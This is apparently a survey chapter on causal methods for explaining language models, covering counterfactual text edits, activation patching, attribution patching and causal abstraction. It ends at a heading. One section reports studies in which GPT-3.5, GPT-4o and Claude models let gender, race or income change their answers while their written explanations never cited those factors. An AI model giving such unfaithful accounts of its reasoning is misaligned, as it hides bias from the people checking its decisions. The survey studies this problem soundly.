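Hiring audits can swap names from a list, but changing bad service to good throughout a review takes more than a list of word substitutions. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) considered such rewrites too hard to generate automatically at the time, so in *CausaLM* they changed the model's representation of the text instead. Suppose a classifier predicts the mood of news articles, and articles about a certain politician also use angrier adjectives. A correlation between the politician and the prediction could come from the politician or the adjectives. CausaLM trains a second copy of the language model until its representation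 no longer reveals the politician but still reveals the adjectives. The difference between predictions from the two representations estimates the politician's effect on the prediction.

Deleting the politician's name would not have been enough, because a classifier could probably still identify the person from the rest of the article. An edit can therefore fail because it changes too little of the text, and not only because it changes too much.

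Abraham and colleagues built a dataset, CEBaB, to test such methods. They asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews so that the food, service, ambiance or noise became good, bad or unmentioned, with everything else unchanged. The dataset contains 15,089 texts. Five people checked each text, and in 99 percent of the edits a majority agreed that the intended concept had the intended value. Changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average and the predictions of BERT, a widely used language model, by 1.90. The same change in service raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars and BERT's predictions by 1.42, so BERT gave service more weight than people did.

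The explanation methods had to predict the effect of each edit without seeing the edited text. The baseline was a simple form of matching that found another diner's review with the desired combination of concepts and compared the model's predictions for the two reviews. Most established methods did worse than this baseline, including CausaLM, which was at a disadvantage because it can only estimate the effect of removing a concept.

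### Generated edits and matched texts

By 2023, language models could write the edits. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to change one concept while holding fixed its confounders but not its mediators. They used CEBaB to compare the generated edits with several kinds of matching. The table gives the average error in the estimated effects for five models.

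| Substitute for the missing text | One text | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Edit by a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Match with the same predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Match by propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |

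Choosing by propensity score did worse than choosing at random. The score here is the probability that a review reports, for example, good service. A classifier can usually tell this from the text, so the scores of reviews with and without it hardly overlap, and they give little information about the food or the noise.

The paper's own matching method performed best. It trains a language model to place each review close to correct ChatGPT edits of it and far from edits that changed the wrong concept. To separate the two kinds of edit, it uses classifiers to predict the concepts in each generated text and discards edits in which a confounder also changed. This check works only for concepts that the analyst has listed. Matching is also up to 1,000 times faster than generating edits, which matters for a company that has to explain many decisions.

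Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, obtained the opposite ranking using texts generated from a structural causal model instead of existing texts. For a set of job applications, the model's equations set each applicant's attributes, such as race, gender, age, education and experience. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from these values, a template and some invented facts about the applicant. To produce the counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recalculate everything it affects, and have GPT-4o write the statement again with no randomness, keeping the background variables, template and invented facts the same. Changing an applicant's gender can therefore also change her education and experience. Counterfactual fairness requires these further changes, which swapping a name in an existing text does not make.

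They did the same for interviews with nurses about workplace violence and for descriptions of medical symptoms. The table gives each method's average error and how often it ranked two effects correctly.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a model trained on the same prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Generated edits | 0.55 | 0.49 |

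Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how CEBaB was made. People and language models both edit a review by changing a few words, so generated edits resemble the human ones. In the new data, the correct answer depends on equations that the editing model was never given. Even if the prompt allows education to change with gender, the model has to estimate by how much. Matching has an advantage because the texts it chooses from were produced by the same equations and the same writer as the correct answers.

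How well matching works depends on what is being explained. The best method's error was 0.16 for a small model trained on the same task but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where matching on predicted concepts did almost as well. On CEBaB, a similar method had done no better than random choice. An analyst who wants to know how a model responds to a small change in wording should still generate edits. Neither approach reliably estimates the effect of a change in someone's life without good evidence about what else would have changed.

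Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o was less sensitive to race, gender and age than the models trained on their data, and suggest that its developers deliberately reduced this sensitivity. Their figures are mixed, since GPT-4o was more sensitive to race on the nurse interviews than any of the other four models. On the job applications, gender affects the correct label only through characteristics such as education and experience, so low sensitivity to gender may mean that GPT-4o gave those characteristics less weight. GPT-4o was also not trained on the labels.

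### Testing a model's stated reasons

Researchers can use concept effects to check language models' explanations of their own answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left the rest of the question unchanged, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, in 70 percent. The model's explanations mentioned age, skills and personality but never gender.

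They measure a concept's effect by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when a change leaves the probabilities of the answers the same and grows as they move apart. In the nursing example, the probability of choosing candidate A rose from 0.26 to 0.70, so the effect of gender is

0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42

The explanations never mention gender. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across all the concepts in a question, between a concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it as a reason. GPT-4o identified the concepts, wrote the edited questions and judged which concepts each explanation cited. The table gives average scores for 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical exams, with 90 percent intervals.

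| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, all of which date from 2024 or earlier. The individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man checks an oven, a low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the model must say who is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, because the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's incomes, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. The mention of income evidently made GPT-4o more cautious, but it never gave this as a reason in its explanations. GPT-3.5 had the highest average score but more often concealed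 bias, which is arguably worse.

Karvonen and Marks found the same omission in hiring. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who reads a model's reasoning to check for discrimination could therefore miss it.

An explanation can receive a low faithfulness score without being misleading. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. If a question gives a candidate's age and also says that she has worked for 30 years, deleting her age may barely change the answer, because the model can infer it from her experience. Age would then seem to have little effect, and an explanation that correctly mentioned it would receive a lower score. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several related concepts at once, which would show their joint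 influence but not how much each contributes.

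## Intervening on a network's internal activations

Editing a text can show that a word affected a language model's output, but not how the network used the word. Researchers investigate this by intervening on the network's activations. Karvonen and Marks edited activations to reduce gaps in hiring decisions, and the same kind of intervention can also show which parts of a network produce a behaviour.

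### A causal system with known equations

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector of numbers. A series of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Every head and block adds its output to the token's vector. After the last layer, the network converts the last token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

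These steps form a structural causal model. The activations are its variables, and anyone who has the network's weights knows every equation. An analyst studying loan applicants has to guess the graph, allow for hidden confounders and work with only one observed outcome per person. An analyst studying a network can read the graph from the code and set any activation to any value, so a hidden common cause cannot mislead her. She can also run the same sentence again under a different intervention, which removes the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

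Nested counterfactuals are also easy to compute. To find what the network would output if one component took its value from a different input, the analyst runs the network on that input, saves the component's activation and inserts it into a run on the original input. Computing a nested counterfactual from admissions records required an untestable independence assumption.

These advantages apply only to questions about the network. No change to its activations can show how race affected an applicant's schooling. The analyst still has to choose which components to change, what to replace them with and how to measure the output, and each choice can affect the answer.

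### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a network with the activation from another run. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with two short prompts.

1. **Clean run.** Give the network "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which it predicts "Paris", and save its activations.
2. **Altered run.** Give it "The Colosseum is in", for which it predicts "Rome".
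3. **Patched run.** Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and token with the saved one. The network computes everything after that point as usual.
4. **Measurement.** Compare the outputs of the patched and altered runs.

A common output measure is the difference between two logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the altered run and 2 in the patched run. Restoring this one activation then recovers 6 of the 8 points between the altered and clean runs.

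The analyst can also reverse the experiment by running the Eiffel Tower prompt and inserting an activation from the Colosseum run, which disables the component instead of restoring it. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list zero and the component's average activation over a data set as other common replacements.

One example uses a network that identifies recorded sounds. Its activations for a vacuum cleaner were saved and inserted, one feed-forward block at a time, while the network processed a recording of rain. Replacing the first block's output raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the prediction. Replacing only the second or only the third block's output also changed the prediction. More than one component can therefore be enough on its own to produce a prediction.

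### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used patching to study how GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, associates occupations with gender. For the prompt "The nurse said that", they measured the ratio

y = P(he) / P(she)

Given a prompt containing the word "nurse", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, so y, the ratio of the first to the second, was 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised y to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in y, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

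They then split this effect for each component z, such as a neuron or an attention head. Here y(input, z) is the ratio when the network receives one word but z takes the value it would have for another word.

- **Natural direct effect:** the average of y(man, z<sub>nurse</sub>) / y(nurse, z<sub>nurse</sub>) − 1. The input changes and the component keeps its old value.
- **Natural indirect effect:** the average of y(nurse, z<sub>man</sub>) / y(nurse, z<sub>nurse</sub>) − 1. The input stays the same and the component takes its new value.

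The study of neurons used 2,873 prompts, built from 17 sentence templates and 169 occupations. The average total effect was 112 for the small version of GPT-2 and 225 for the largest. It was 0.12 for a small version with random weights, so training created almost all of the effect. In the trained small version, the effect averaged 129 for occupations stereotypically associated with women and 15 for those associated with men.

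To study attention heads, the researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which GPT-2 could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" and measured how much this shifted probability between the two continuations.

In both studies, a small part of the network had as much effect as the whole. Changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing them all, and the first six heads selected were in two neighbouring layers. About 4 percent of neurons were enough to match the effect of all neurons, and more than half of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer. These figures make the effect look more concentrated than it is. Many of the remaining heads and neurons push the output in the opposite direction, so a few strong components can match the total effect even though others also matter.

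The total effect also includes more than bias. An unbiased GPT-2 would have given "he" and "she" equal chances after "nurse", so y would have been 1. Changing the word to "man" would still have raised y to 13.1, a total effect of 12.1. Some of the neurons may carry the information that "man" goes with "he", and removing them would damage the model's grammar along with its stereotypes.

In the small version, the neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another. Part of the difference could come from measuring effects with a ratio. If many small effects each multiplied the ratio, separate effects adding up to 4.0 would produce a joint effect of about e⁴ − 1 = 54. But Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures, so the ratio is probably not the whole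 explanation.

### Tracing where a network recalls a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied patching to factual recall and called the method causal tracing. In the clean run, the network completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the altered run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the network usually no longer gives that answer. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore one activation to its value from the clean run.

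Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in the largest version of GPT-2. The noise reduced the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They inferred that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers store facts about the subject. They then developed ROME, which changes a fact by editing the weights of one such block. It worked well, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores these facts.

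Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing of a fact shows where to edit it. They took 652 facts known to the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, edited each fact at several layers and compared the results with the tracing results. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

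ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues based their finding on four editing methods and five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in editing success, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points.

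Hase and colleagues suggest that a network builds up information about a subject over many layers, so a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They still consider tracing informative about where information passes during a run, which is a different question from where a change to the weights would work best. Their tests covered only short factual prompts and models of up to six billion parameters.

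A component with a large indirect effect may not be the best one to edit when removing bias from a network, although Vig and colleagues hoped that mediation analysis could show where to intervene. An engineer would have to try edits in several places and compare the results.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and prompt, which is too expensive when a layer has tens of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together using gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each activation changes slightly. If M is the output measure, a is the current activation and a′ is its replacement, then

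estimated effect = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

For each pair of prompts, this takes one run on each prompt to record the activations and one backward pass to compute every gradient.

The formula assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from a to a′. Suppose M = a² and the activation changes from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect.

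Attention heads are prone to a severe form of this error. A head compares a "query" vector from the current token with "key" vectors from that token and the ones before it, and converts the matches into weights that add up to 1. When nearly all the weight is on one token, a small change in a query or key has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change could redirect the head to another token. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that attribution patching missed many important queries and keys for this reason. Their correction computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

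Early tests showed that the estimates could be poor. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation in exact effects and were about twice as large as they should have been.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component, whose response to the change is curved, not straight. They add a second-order term,

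½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a)

where H contains the second derivatives of M. In the example with M = a², H is 2 and the extra term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which gives the correct total of 8. For larger changes, they divide the path from a to a′ into steps and correct each one.

The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects. In the "names" task, the network completes a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the book to", where the right answer is "Anna". In the "facts" task, it completes a factual statement.

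| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Five steps nearly eliminate the error in two of the models on the names task, but they barely help on facts. With Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and doubles the error.

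Errors of this size can hide an important component. On the names task in GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 has the seventh-largest effect under exact patching. The gradient estimate is less than a quarter of that effect and ranks the head 27th. One correction raises it to 12th. Zhang and Wang also flag doubtful estimates by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the gradient estimate. For this head the ratio was 1.32, well above their threshold of 0.3. In a test on Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 40 percent of components and caught 89 percent of the components whose errors exceeded half the true effect. About two-thirds of the flags were false alarms, so the method is best used to choose which components to check.

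Another way to reduce the error is to measure some effects exactly on an initial set of prompts, then use the errors found there to correct the estimates on later prompts for the same task. The correction can carry over because, in a GPT-2 example in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), each component's error was similar from one prompt to the next. Four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error. On factual completion, the method reduced the error in components' average effects by 75 to 79 percent, with no exact measurements on the later prompts. The initial measurements are worth the computation only in an analysis of at least a few thousand prompts.

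### Redundant components and interactions

Even exact patching can miss an important component. Suppose an output is on if either of two components, A or B, is on. Both are on in the clean run and off in the altered run. Disabling only A in the clean run doesn't change the output, because B keeps it on, and the same is true in reverse. An analyst who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though disabling both turns the output off.

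Restoring components in the altered run gives a different result. Turning on either one is enough to turn on the output, so each has an effect of 1. The difference between the two measurements is the interaction:

interaction = effect of disabling − effect of restoring

The table also shows what happens if the output needs both components.

| Rule for the output | Disable A | Restore A | Interaction | Disable both |
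|---|---|---|---|---|
| On if either is on | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| On only if both are on | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

Restoring an activation that carries necessary information can leave the output unchanged, as in the second row, where A has no effect without B. Lincroft and colleagues can therefore be wrong when they write that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that real networks behave in both ways. It calls the effect of restoring a component the pure indirect effect, and the effect of disabling it the natural indirect effect. The natural indirect effect equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. (Vig and colleagues follow Pearl in using "natural indirect effect" for the pure indirect effect.) Disabling is now the more common test, so many published rankings of components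 include interactions.

They measured both effects for all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts from the names task. In the altered prompts, all the names were replaced so that none appeared twice. The output measure is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the name repeated in the original prompt.

| Head | Restoring (rank) | Disabling (rank) | Interaction |
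|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| Layer 4, head 11 | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |

Head 9 in layer 9 helps copy the correct name to the output. It has the largest effect of any head when restored, but disabling it has little effect because the rest of the network makes up for most of the loss. The other three heads help the network detect the repeated name and avoid it. They have almost no effect when restored alone, because they depend on other heads that are still processing a sentence with no repeated name. Ranking heads by either test would therefore put some important ones far down the list.

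Because the formula is symmetrical, swapping the labels of the clean and altered prompts would make the disabling effect the "pure" one, with its sign reversed. The term therefore does not mean that restoring gives a component's true effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues want researchers to report the interaction because it shows how far a component's effect depends on the rest of the network. They do not recommend replacing one ranking with the other.

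Particular components also interact. In another task, GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 41. Disabling the feed-forward block in layer 1 reduced the output measure by 0.374, and disabling the one in layer 2 reduced it by 0.517. Disabling both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate reductions, so each block partly compensates for the loss of the other.

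Components can switch from helpful to harmful when others are disabled. On the names task, disabling the 26 heads that earlier researchers identified as responsible for the behaviour lowered the output measure by 4.75, while disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the 26 are working but push towards the wrong name when the 26 are disabled.

A head's own interaction does not show which other components it interacts with. Kevin Ro Wang and four co-authors, who first mapped these heads, discovered several "backup" heads by disabling a group of name-copying heads together. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups most similar to the main group have about the same effect whether or not that group is working, even though all three have negative interactions. Another backup head has an interaction close to zero, yet its effect rises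 from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main group is disabled. Finding such relationships requires testing combinations, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, in addition to larger groups.

Interactions tend to be small when the clean and altered prompts are very similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the rest of the network responds linearly to the change, and that its maximum possible size grows with how far the activations move. In GPT-2 small, the rankings from restoring and disabling had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation was 0.60 on a gender-bias task from Vig and colleagues, so a list of the heads most responsible for bias could depend on which test the researcher used.

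Choosing more similar prompts does not solve the problem. On the names task, swapping the two names instead of replacing them all raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.92. But the ranking obtained by disabling heads then left out four that help detect repeated names, because a swapped sentence still has a repeated name and those heads behave much the same way on it.

### Activations that never occur naturally

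A patched run combines activations from two inputs, and no real input may produce that combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two neurons whose natural activations all lie within a circle. If the circle has radius 1 and is centred on zero, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. They prove that patching individual neurons will eventually produce such points for almost any shape of the region of natural activations. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes, because it contains every combination of the neurons' natural values.

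Such a point can switch on a part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose a later neuron fires only when the two values add up to more than 1.5. The sum never exceeds about 1.41 within the circle, so the neuron never fires on real inputs. The patched values add up to 2, so the neuron fires. If the neuron changes the output, the analyst will credit the patched activation with an effect it never has in normal use. The result could match the analyst's hypothesis and seem to confirm it.

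Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations for three common kinds of intervention and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. This did not show that earlier conclusions were wrong, because an unnatural activation does not undermine a claim about the output if later layers do not use the unnatural part, which depends on the network. It could still undermine a claim about the steps between the intervention and the output.

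The proposed remedy is a training penalty called the counterfactual latent loss. It applies to methods that learn which part of an activation to replace, and it favours replacements that keep the activation close to natural ones. On a seven-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate at producing the intended behaviour. In small artificial tasks, a version targeting only the directions that affect behaviour also made interventions work better on unfamiliar cases.

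Grant and colleagues describe this as a first step. The penalty reduces every kind of divergence without identifying which kind is harmful, so a small remaining divergence could still activate a hidden pathway. Ordinary activation patching has no training stage, so it cannot use the penalty. Researchers using it can instead check how far the patched activations are from natural ones and repeat the experiment with other pairs of prompts.

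## Testing whether a network follows a proposed causal model

Patching can show that a component affects a network's output, but not what the component computes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that a network's weights give all its equations but not a description that a person can follow. A researcher can propose such a description as a short algorithm and test whether the network works the same way.

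In causal abstraction, interventions on a simple causal model have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the network. A researcher can test for this by changing a variable in the causal model, making the corresponding change in the network and comparing the two outputs.

### Swapping an intermediate sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. A person might add the first two and then the third, so the proposed causal model is

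S = x + y, output = S + z

A researcher who suspects that a group of neurons, L, carries S can test this with an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a source and a base.

1. Run the network on the source, (4, 5, 6), and save the activations of L. If she is right, they represent 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the network on the base, (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations of L with the saved ones.
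3. Make the same change in the proposed model. With S = 9 and z = 3, its output is 12.
4. Check whether the network's output is also 12.

This is activation patching with an exact predicted output. If L carried only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if L carried the sum of all three numbers, it would be 15. Either result would count against the proposed model.

An output of 12 would not prove the model right, because a network that first added y and z would also produce 12. Each number in the source is three more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing the sum of any two numbers adds six. The researcher therefore needs to test many different pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the network and the proposed model give the same output.

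Suppose L really carries y + z, and the network adds x afterwards.

| Base | Source | Proposed model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 |
| (2, 4, 6) | (3, 1, 7) | 3 + 1 + 6 = 10 | 2 + 1 + 7 = 10 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (7, 0, 1) | 7 + 0 + 3 = 10 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| (5, 5, 0) | (2, 2, 9) | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 5 + 2 + 9 = 16 |

Two of the four outputs match, so the IIA is 50 percent, even though the network adds every input correctly when nobody intervenes. A complete test would cover every ordered pair of the 1,000 possible inputs and would also swap the neurons that should carry z. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares rival causal models of a version of GPT-2 trained to add three numbers. Some add a different pair first, and another adds all three at once.

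*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that correctly computes "p and q" for all four combinations of true and false, but only partly follows the proposed causal model. The model has two intermediate variables, and each can be tested with 16 ordered pairs of inputs. The network's output matches the causal model's in 26 of the 32 tests, an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81.25 percent.

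Many researchers use a probe, a classifier trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A probe can succeed by finding information the network never uses. But an interchange intervention changes the output only if later parts of the network respond to the activations the researcher changed.

Geiger, Lu and their colleagues also applied the method to a difficult test of logic, in which a network must say how two sentences containing words such as "every", "some" and "not" are related. A classifier based on BERT got 88 percent right, and an older type of network got 46 percent. The BERT classifier partly matched a causal model that works out the relation phrase by phrase, while the older network showed no sign of matching it.

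### Finding the direction that carries a variable

Sometimes no single neuron carries the variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

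The output is true if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

Suppose a researcher thinks h₁ represents p. She takes p = 0, q = 1 as the base, which gives activations of (−0.34, 0.94), and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, which gives (0.60, 1.28). Changing p to 1 in the base should make the output true. But replacing only h₁ with its source value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays false, because h₁ depends on q as well as p.

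A direction through both neurons works better. An activation's position along u = (0.94, 0.34) is exactly p. The researcher can therefore move the base activation v to the position of the source activation s along u, and leave the rest of v alone:

v′ = v + ⟨s − v, u⟩u

In this example, ⟨s − v, u⟩ is 1, so v′ is (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88 and the output is true, as the proposed model predicts.

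In a large network, nobody knows the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds it by training.

1. Choose a layer, a variable in the proposed model and a number of directions.
2. Start with random directions at right angles to one another, and swap the positions along them from source runs into base runs.
3. Compare the network's outputs with those of the proposed model, and adjust the directions to reduce the disagreement. The network's weights stay fixed.
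4. Measure the IIA, preferably on pairs that played no part in the search.

Geiger, Wu and their colleagues first tried this on a small network that receives four objects and must determine whether the first two and the last two either both match or both differ. The proposed model checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100 percent, while the best result for groups of whole neurons was 73 percent. In the third layer, DAS did no better than chance. These scores come from the input pairs used in the search, but later researchers found the same pattern on new input pairs.

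DAS also reached 100 percent in BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "someone is talking in a car" follows from "someone is talking in a taxi." The proposed model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the word in the first sentence ("taxi") implies the word in the second ("car").

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

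Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers often tested new methods on tasks they chose themselves, which made the methods hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which has fixed tasks, fixed pairs of inputs and a private test set.

Half of the benchmark evaluates methods for finding variables. In one task, the proposed model adds two-digit numbers, carrying a one when the units add up to ten or more. The carry is 1 for the base 17 + 25 and 0 for the source 30 + 47, so replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. In another task, the variable is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. In a third task, the variables are a city's continent, country and language, and swapping one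 must leave the others unchanged.

The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1 8B in percent, first averaged over layers and then for the best layer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns without labels to describe activations with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The last column is explained below the table.

| Variable | Whole activation | Chosen neurons | Sparse autoencoder | DAS | Best later entry |
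|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of answer | 46 / 68 | 66 / 73 | 58 / 65 | 77 / 91 | 81 / 94 |
| Answer letter | 77 / 100 | 86 / 100 | 80 / 99 | 94 / 100 | 95 / 100 |
| Continent | 53 / 62 | 68 / 80 | 64 / 72 | 75 / 83 | 84 / 89 |
| Country | 47 / 53 | 53 / 59 | 50 / 57 | 58 / 64 | 70 / 79 |
| Language | 47 / 57 | 58 / 64 | 55 / 57 | 63 / 70 | 72 / 79 |
| Carried one | 35 / 45 | 47 / 58 | 38 / 55 | 54 / 65 | 53 / 65 |

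Among the original methods, DAS has the highest average for every variable. Mueller and colleagues do not find this surprising, because DAS uses the proposed model to build its directions, while the others use it at most to choose among existing features. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons, although researchers developed them partly because single neurons seemed hard to interpret.

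The results are weakest for the carried one. In Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model, every method performed at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not carry a one, or may represent the carry in a form that straight directions don't capture. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in Llama, mentions representations in which the angle or length of a vector encodes the information.

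The last column comes from a competition that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues ran on the benchmark and reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). One team's two extensions of DAS, which add non-linear steps, raised the average score by 9 to 12 points on the city variables but did not improve the score for the carried one. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that learns its features without labels and then selects the useful ones. It beat DAS on continents and came within two points of it on the other tasks for Llama. These results are from the benchmark's validation data, not its private test set.

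The other half of the benchmark tests methods for finding a circuit, the set of components responsible for a behaviour. The tester gives every component outside the circuit its activation from the source run and calculates

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(network) − m(none))

Here m measures how strongly the output favours the base's correct answer over the source's, and "none" means every component has its source activation. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit favours the correct answer as strongly as the whole network does. The benchmark averages the distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower scores are better.

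On the names task in GPT-2, random circuits scored 0.75, exact patching 0.02 and a multi-step gradient method 0.03. In Qwen-2.5, exact patching did much worse, scoring 0.49, while the gradient method scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues had run exact patching on fewer examples, and it can miss interactions between components. Later entries mostly matched the best earlier scores, but one that did well on the names task scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where a simple gradient method had scored 0.09.

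### Several models can pass the same tests

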